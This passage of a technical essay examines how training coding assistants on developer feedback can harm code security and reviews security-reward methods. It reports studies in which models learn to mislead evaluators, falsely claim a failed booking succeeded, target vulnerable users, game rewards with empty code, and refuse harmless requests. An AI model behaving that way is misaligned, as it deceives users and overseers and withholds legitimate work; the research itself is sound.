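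The mix of agents also affects the gap in merge rates. OpenAI's Codex submitted about 65% of all the requests but only about 22% of the security-related ones, and reviewers merged around 86% of its requests whether or not they were security-related. Codex therefore raises the overall merge rate for ordinary work much more than the rate for security work. Comparing the two kinds of work within each agent, and weighting the results by each agent's number of security-related requests, reduces the gap from 15.8 points to about 4. This correction overlaps with the one for description length, because Codex also writes unusually short descriptions.

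The evidence that reviewers are especially strict with agents' security work is weak. Siddiq and colleagues concluded that reviewers are, after finding that the gap between security-related and other requests was only 4.3 points for human developers in the same projects and 3.7 times as large for agents. But after adjusting for the mix, the gap for agents is about the same as the one for humans.

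More fundamentally, knowing that a pull request is about security doesn't tell us whether its code is secure. A change that adds a login system counts as security-related even if it stores passwords in plain text, and an ordinary feature can be secure without being counted. A low merge rate for security-related pull requests might even mean that reviewers were catching bad security code.

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, came closer to the right comparison. They ran a static analyser on 675 security-related requests from the same collection, before and after each change, and found that 104 introduced at least one new alert. Their published percentages are enough to work out how often reviewers merged requests with and without new alerts, leaving out those still open:

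| Agent | Merged with a new alert | Merged without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5 of 6 | 17 of 25 |
| Copilot | 13 of 28 | 97 of 185 |
| Cursor | 3 of 6 | 24 of 36 |
| Devin | 15 of 25 | 59 of 125 |
| OpenAI Codex | 15 of 15 | 106 of 122 |
| All | 51 of 80 (64%) | 303 of 493 (61%) |

Overall, reviewers merged pull requests with new alerts slightly more often than those without, but the reverse was true for Copilot and Cursor. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 9 percentage points in favour of requests without alerts to 14 points in favour of those with them. Requests with alerts were also more likely to still be open. Counting open requests as not merged reverses the overall result, with merge rates of 49% for requests with an alert and 53% for those without.

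These figures fit a weak signal better than strong selection in either direction, but the sample is too small to be sure. Alerts aren't confirmed vulnerabilities, and over a third of them concerned search patterns that can run very slowly. The requests were also about security, so reviewers had more reason than usual to look for flaws.

This makes merging look less promising as a source of security information than it did in the earlier comparison of signals, which assumed that teams really review their code. Siddiq and colleagues found that half of the agents' other requests closed within about seven minutes, which leaves little time for a security review. Rabbi and colleagues found that security-related requests containing test code had about half the odds of merging as those without it, after allowing for the size of the change and other factors. If the tests themselves caused some of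 that difference, a model trained on merges could learn to leave them out.

### Experiments on training for approval

Controlled experiments can show what happens when a reward depends on what people can easily check. The experiment closest to programming is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the training method Ouyang and colleagues used.

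Wen and colleagues found that their evaluators, ten students with programming experience, usually judged code by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore trained a model to write programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, out of 34 on average. Passing those two tests predicted the evaluators' opinions better than correctness did.

The students then had up to ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. They approved programs from the trained model 14.3 percentage points more often than programs from the original, although correctness had hardly improved. When a program was wrong, they approved it 47.9% of the time, up from 29.6%. Their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, even though they spent slightly longer on each program.

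The incorrect programs had become harder to recognise as wrong. Many passed every test the students wrote, contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, and had a more tangled structure. A version trained to pass all the tests misled people much less and wrote more correct programs, which suggests that the problem came from the narrow reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

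*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) identifies serious problems with the experiment. Most of the criticism concerns its other half, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The training software had cut the stories so short that about 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the reward wasn't given the stories. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these and other problems in one version of the experiment and switched to a newer model, training raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

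The programming half had milder versions of the same fault. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain some of the loss of readability. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the study with people, so they weakened this result but didn't overturn it. They also accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

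The programming result is relevant to security because insecure code can pass ordinary tests, just as the wrong programs passed the students' tests. For example, a program that stores passwords in plain text can pass an ordinary login test. But Wen and colleagues measured whether programs gave correct answers, not whether an attacker could exploit them. They also used a stand-in for human approval as the reward, not the reactions of developers at work.

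An experiment with simulated users comes closer to the kind of feedback companies collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but more often discouraged users from travelling.

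The assistant could also behave badly with only a few users. In a therapy-like setting, 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged harmful behaviour. The assistant learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

A coding model might similarly learn to leave out security checks only in projects where nobody looks for them, such as those without a static analyser. An average over all requests could miss this, so the second test should include requests like those in the model's training and report results separately for each kind of project. Public benchmarks may not be enough, since Williams and colleagues found that scores for sycophancy and toxicity often hardly changed after training. Adding safety examples to the training data sometimes improved those scores without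 making the assistant much less harmful.

The researchers designed the simulated ratings so that harmful behaviour could score highly, and the experiment involved no code or real users. It shows what a model can learn from bad feedback, but it didn't measure how often developers give feedback bad enough to have the same effect.

OpenAI's sycophantic update to ChatGPT involved real users, and it shows how a company can miss the damage. OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable results and released the update.

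The trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had added to the training reward. If people rate flattery highly, it will raise both the reward and the trial results. A coding company would make the same mistake if it trained a model on acceptance and then used a higher acceptance rate as evidence that the model had improved. OpenAI also believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Adding acceptance to a coding model's reward could weaken an existing security reward in the same way.

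After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials looked good. A coding company could apply the same rule to the second test and block a release if security falls, whatever the acceptance rate.

Later work, including the sycophancy experiment by Shapira and colleagues and Cursor's experience with Composer, has supported parts of this picture. But none of the experiments described here trained a coding model on real developers' reactions and then checked whether its code had become easier to attack. Cursor's account of Composer and GitHub's account of Copilot don't include such a comparison either.

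Researchers studying other ways to improve generated code often don't measure such side effects either. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making generated code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 measured any of these qualities besides the one the technique was meant to improve. A company that trains on developers' reactions already has the checkpoints for the second test, and can run it without showing developers any planted flaws.

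## Adding a security reward that developers do not supply

If feedback favors insecure code, or contains too little information about security, the company has to reward security separately. In the running example, an extra reward of just over 0.03 was enough. Deciding which code should get the reward is the hard part, since most developers can't tell which code is secure.

Rewarding working code is no substitute for rewarding secure code. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, with three rewards. They then gave each copy 85 database tasks in which careless code would let an attacker inject commands into a query.

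| Reward used in training | Code works | Analyser finds no flaw | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55 | 75 | 50 |
| Unit tests only | 74 | 5 | 3 |
| Static analyser only | 54 | 85 | 54 |
| Average of the two | 73 | 85 | 73 |

When unit tests were the only reward, the model wrote more working code, but nearly all of it was vulnerable to injection. Training on developers' feedback could have a similar effect if developers accept code mainly because it works. Security may fall this sharply only on database queries, though. On a broader set of 164 tasks, training on unit tests alone lowered the share of code without detected flaws only from 39% to 35%.

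### Training on pairs of secure and insecure code

One way to supply the missing preference for secure code is to include it in the training data. A language model writes two versions of a program, one with a known flaw and one without, and preference training makes the secure version more likely. Each pair is already labeled, so developers don't have to notice the flaw.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write about 10,000 such pairs in Python, based on a list of 534 known security issues. Static analysers found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. One round of repairs reduced this to 12.7%. Three rounds reduced it to 9.4%, but the code became over-engineered, and a model trained on it did slightly worse on both security and ordinary programming.

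The two versions of a program are usually almost identical. In the Flask registration function, for example, one saves `password` and the other saves `generate_password_hash(password)`. Ordinary preference training compares all the tokens, which dilutes the lesson. Localized preference optimization, the method Hasan and colleagues proposed, compares only the tokens that differ:

loss = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α × log-probability of the other tokens in the secure version

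Δ measures how much more likely the model is to generate the distinctive tokens of the secure version than those of the insecure one. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and γ is the target margin in favor of the secure version. The last term, weighted by α, keeps the model writing sensible code around the fix.

The team tested the method on StarCoder2, another 7-billion-parameter model. Analysers found flaws in 56.3% of the original model's programs. That fell to 31.6% after the model learned to imitate the secure examples, and to 11.4% after localized preference training. When preference training compared all the tokens instead, 32.0% of programs had flaws, no better than with imitation alone. The share of ordinary problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 33.2% to 38.9%, mostly during the imitation stage.

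These security scores came from the same two analysers the team had used to clean the training data. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, retested the method on CWEval, a benchmark that runs both functional and security tests. The share of C and C++ tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder solved with working, secure code fell from 28.9% to 23.1%. The training pairs were all in Python, so the training may not have carried over to other languages.

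Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ProSec*, built preference pairs around the weaknesses of the model they wanted to improve. They generated programming tasks likely to make it write insecure code, created fixes, and added a round of preference training after all its other training. Independent teams disagree about how this affects a model's ability to write working code.

Quan and colleagues applied localization to reinforcement learning in a method called SRCode. The model first learns from examples to detect and repair flaws. A teacher model then reads each new program and marks the tokens that protect it, each of which earns a fixed bonus. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, it spreads a penalty evenly over the whole program. The share of CWEval tasks solved with working, secure code rose from 28.9% to 38.5% in C and C++, and from 45.0% to 54.2% in Python. The score on a general programming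 benchmark rose from 65.9% to 69.5%. The team acknowledges that the teacher's knowledge of security limits the method.

### Scoring whatever the model writes

Reinforcement learning needs an automatic judge that can score code nobody has seen before. The method of Yao and colleagues, called REAL, uses a static analyser that checks whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query. Its reward is:

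α × security + (1 − α) × share of unit tests passed

The security reward is 1 if the analyser finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. Code that does not run gets −1 instead. On the 164 broader tasks, the share of programs that worked rose from 30% to 76%, the share without detected flaws from 39% to 83%, and the share with both from 11% to 62%. But the same analyser produced both the reward and the security score, so the model may have learned partly to pass that analyser's checks.

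*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) also lowers the reward for code that passes its tests but triggers serious analyser findings. It gives partial credit for partly working code because a model learns very little from an all-or-nothing reward when few of its programs pass every test.

Analysers are slow, and many need a complete program that compiles. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a language model to detect flaws and used its output as the reward. Their method, SecCoderX, uses 24,000 practice tasks, each designed to provoke a particular kind of flaw, and the detector is told which kind to look for. Across four benchmarks, the detector found 81% of flawed programs on average, and 59% of the programs it flagged did have flaws.

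Even this imperfect judge helped. Averaged over two security benchmarks, the share of secure code from Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, while its score for working code fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. A combined measure, in which secure code counts only to the extent that it works, rose from 32.5% to 35.8%.

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) starts by teaching the model explicit security rules. A model sees the rules relevant to a request, reasons through them and writes an answer. The team keeps the answers that pass automatic checks and trains the model to imitate them. They then train it on a larger set of tasks with reinforcement learning, using an analyser to check security and tests to check function. The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter model.

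| Measure | Original | After learning rules | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw found by an analyser (CodeLMSec) | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| Works and is secure (CWEval, Python) | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Correct on general problems (HumanEval+) | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| Correct on general problems (MBPP+) | 68.5% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

Security looks almost solved in the first row but barely improved in the second. The benchmarks contain different tasks, but the gap is still a good reason not to rely on an analyser's score alone.

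### When writing nothing is the safest answer

In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded their model only for a clean analyser report, and it learned to produce empty code or comments, which have no vulnerabilities. Hasan and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they removed the term that preserves the rest of the program. The share of StarCoder2's programs with detected flaws fell further, from 11.4% to 8.0%, so a company that looked only at the security score would have chosen this version, even though the share of ordinary problems it solved dropped from 38.9% to 27.4%.

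REAL counters this with unit tests and the penalty for code that does not run. SecCoderX has no unit tests for its practice tasks, so it compares each new program with what the original model wrote:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

Format is 1 for a properly marked code block, and security is 2 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 if it does. Length is 1 if the program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the original, −0.5 if it is 30–50% shorter, and −2 outside those limits. Similarity compares the structure of the two programs on a scale from 0 to 1. Some invented cases show how this works:

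| Program | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure, same length | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 | 2 |
| Secure, about the same length, similarity 0.8 | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Empty | 1 + 2 − 2 − 2 × 2 × 1 | −3 |
| Secure, 67% longer, similarity 0.8 | 1 + 2 − 2 − 2 × 2 × 1.8 | −6.2 |

The formula discourages empty code, but the last row shows that it can also penalize secure code. If hashing passwords lengthened a registration function from 6 lines to 10, the secure version would earn a lower reward than no code. The one-line Werkzeug call would avoid this penalty, but a company using the formula should still allow short functions to grow by a few lines, whatever the percentage increase.

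A model can score well on security by refusing to answer, much as it can by writing an empty file. When Liu and colleagues evaluated PurpCode, they also retested SafeCoder, an earlier method that trains on examples of secure and insecure code. SafeCoder raised the model's CodeLMSec score from 39.6% to 97.9%. But the share of harmless requests the model answered on XSTest, a benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous, fell from 86.8% to 23.2%. Its CWEval score fell from 48% to 20%, since a refusal contains no working code.

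PurpCode's reward is 1 for secure code, 0 for insecure code and 0.8 for a refusal, because some requests are malicious. If the model has a 70% chance of writing secure code, trying earns 0.7 on average, so refusing earns more, as it does at any chance below 80%. Liu and colleagues offset this by mixing in ordinary programming problems and basic security questions, on which refusing earns nothing. The finished model answered 96.8% of the XSTest questions, more than the original model did. However, a larger version refused far too often on one benchmark after learning the rules but before reinforcement learning began. For a coding assistant, it would be simpler to keep the 0.8 for refusing malicious requests and give 0 for refusing ordinary ones.

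### When the score rises but security does not

A model can also write real code that exploits gaps in the judge's checks. For instance, it might rewrite a dangerous line so that it no longer matches the analyser's patterns but can still be attacked.

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, tried to close this gap by rewarding code according to attacks that demonstrably succeed. Their system, FALCON, works in four steps:

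1. A language model writes short scripts that call the new code with hostile input. It does not say what the result should be.
2. Automatic checks discard scripts that fake a result, for example by replacing the function they are meant to attack.
3. The remaining scripts run in a sandbox, which records what the program does.
4. Fixed rules look for a crash from a memory error or one of 21 other signs of a successful attack. (Outside training, a language model judges unclear cases.)

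The security reward is 0 if an attack succeeds and 1 otherwise. It makes up half the total reward, and the share of unit tests passed makes up the rest. Le and colleagues compared this with REAL's analyser and with the model in *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026), which scores code step by step as it is written. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and measured how often each wrote working, secure code on 164 new tasks, using tests that none of the rewards used.

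| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM and REAL | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model increased its own training reward. In the smaller model, the rewards from SecCodePRM and REAL kept rising after performance on the hidden tests began to fall. Averaging those two judges did not help, but adding FALCON to either one did. The comparison comes from FALCON's developers, so other researchers need to repeat it. The combined score also does not separate gains in security from gains in working code.

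A second experiment did measure them separately. Coding agents working on real Python projects received FALCON's findings and could repair their code before submitting it. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks that passed the security tests rose from 20.3% to 25.3%, and the share that passed the functional tests rose from 68.8% to 71.0%. By contrast, when a language model judged the source code of smaller programs, its feedback raised the share it considered secure by 16 points but did not improve the results on hidden tests.

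FALCON can only penalise attacks that its scripts attempt and its rules detect. It would catch plain-text passwords only if a script inspected what the program stored and a rule covered the result. To save time, the team wrote the attack scripts once, before training, so a model could learn to resist those scripts and little else. They suggest writing new ones periodically.

The reward for working code can also miss errors. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a search for wrong solutions that pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. A test suite that is good enough to train one model may therefore be too weak to train its successor.

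### Whether developers would accept the safer code

In the SecCoderX paper, Wu and colleagues point out that more secure code is of little use if developers reject it because it doesn't work. They found this to be a serious problem with earlier methods. ProSec training lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval+ score from 79.9% to 59.5%, and SafeCoder training lowered it to 62.1%.

The PurpCode team also found large losses with SafeCoder, but not with ProSec. ProSec raised their model's HumanEval+ score from 79.9% to 82.3%. The two teams used different base models, and one of ProSec's creators helped the PurpCode team set up ProSec. The loss may depend on the details of training, so a company can't assume that a published result will hold for its own model.

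Results from SecCoderX, SRCode and PurpCode suggest that security training need not make code fail much more often. Measuring whether code works as well as whether it is secure, and rejecting methods that break it, therefore answers part of the objection. The other part of the answer is to limit friction, which SecCoderX's length and structure terms do by favouring small repairs to what the model would have written anyway. When Wu and colleagues removed the structure term, security rose by 2 points but the score for working code fell by 5.6.

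Developers may still reject code that stays close to the original. Hashing a password can break an old database column even if it adds only one line of code. Hasan and colleagues also found that their trained models sometimes added error handling and wrapper functions for security, which a developer might find annoying. None of these teams measured whether developers accepted the code, so a company would have to include the trained model's suggestions in its own acceptance study.

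### Three ways to combine security training with feedback

**Add the rewards with weights.** The total reward is the feedback reward plus *w* times the security score. The security score is 1 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 if it does. A judge that makes mistakes reduces the advantage this gives to secure code:

average advantage = *w* × (share of insecure code caught − share of secure code wrongly flagged)

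In the running example, this has to exceed 0.03. Le and colleagues measured the error rates of several judges on CWEval, which give these minimum weights:

| Judge | Insecure code caught | Secure code wrongly flagged | Minimum weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON's fixed rules | 97.4% | 2.3% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 reading the source code | 72.0% | 50.4% | 0.14 |
| CodeQL, a static analyser | 33.6% | 18.0% | 0.19 |

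FALCON's figures overstate how well it would work in training, because here the rules checked programs running on the benchmark's own attack inputs. In training, the system would first have to find such inputs. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are random. If CodeQL always misses a certain pattern, no weight will discourage that pattern, and a larger weight only increases the incentive to use it.

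**The company can refuse updates that lower a security score.** It trains on feedback as usual, tests each new version and discards it if security has fallen. The model never trains on the test results, so it has less opportunity to game them. But the scores are noisy. If, on average, 5% of 450 tasks change from pass to fail by chance and another 5% change the other way, the overall score typically moves by about 1.5 points. Rejecting every version that scores lower would then discard nearly half of all harmless updates. Allowing small drops could let losses build up, so the company should again compare each new version with an old one. Reusing the same tasks also favours versions that happen to do well on them, so the company needs a second set that it doesn't use for these decisions.

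This approach can prevent some losses, but it does not teach the model to write more secure code. If feedback strongly selects against security, the company will reject most of its updates.

**The company could leave security-relevant cases out of feedback training**, so that reactions to login code, for example, would not affect the reward. It should choose these cases based on the request, before it sees the model's answer. Discarding only the answers with detected flaws would repeat Cursor's mistake with Composer's invalid tool calls. Even with careful exclusion, the company may not recognise every request that matters, and a habit of writing shorter code can spread from other tasks to these cases. Filtering the data also did little to fix Meta's reward model based on heart reactions.

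With localization, the company could exclude less of the developer's feedback. It could keep the developer's reaction to the registration function as a whole but ignore that reaction's effect on the few tokens that determine how the password is stored. This approach is untested.

Of the three approaches, only weighted rewards have experimental support here, and those experiments combined security rewards with unit tests, not with developers' reactions. A company could still use all three by adding a security reward for flaws it can test reliably, excluding developers' feedback on requests where it can't, and using hidden attack tests to decide whether to release the assistant.

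### Which training should come last

Later training can undo earlier training. Quan and colleagues came close to testing this when they removed parts of SRCode. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder on examples of detecting and repairing flaws, then used reinforcement learning with or without the token-level security rewards.

| Training | CWEval (C and C++) | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security examples only | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
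| Then reinforcement learning without token rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning with token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Without the token rewards, the later stage lowered all three scores by about 2 points. This is weak evidence of a loss, because the CWEval percentages are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, which would make the drop in the first score a single task. The last two rows differ by more, with the later stage producing a clear gain when it included a security reward and a small loss when it did not.

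Even training unrelated to programming may weaken security. *SoK* (2025) describes an experiment that trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on online comments. The models' code then contained more vulnerabilities but worked at least as well as before. Training on toxic comments increased vulnerabilities by 34%, more than twice the effect of harmless ones. The models wrote solutions to short programming puzzles, which offer few chances for serious security flaws, so the effect on real software could differ.

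Moving security training to the end can lower a model's general programming score. In *SecPI* (2026), this happened to a model that had previously gone through reinforcement learning, but not to one trained to imitate another model's answers. There was only one model of each kind, so other differences between them could explain the result.

Late training can also hide a problem without removing it. Training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an attempt to reverse this in GPT-4o with 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. The model then gave almost no harmful answers on standard tests, but it again gave many on two of the eight test questions when the instructions resembled a coding task. The experiment did not measure vulnerabilities in code, but a company that adds security training after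 training on feedback should still test the model in the kinds of project the feedback came from.

A product like Composer starts a new training cycle every few hours, so its training has no final stage. Many rounds of feedback training will soon follow any security training done beforehand, so the security reward has to be part of every round. None of these experiments used real developers' reactions as the later stage. A company could test this by adapting the earlier two-copy comparison. Both copies would start from a model with security training, and only one would have the security reward added to its feedback training.
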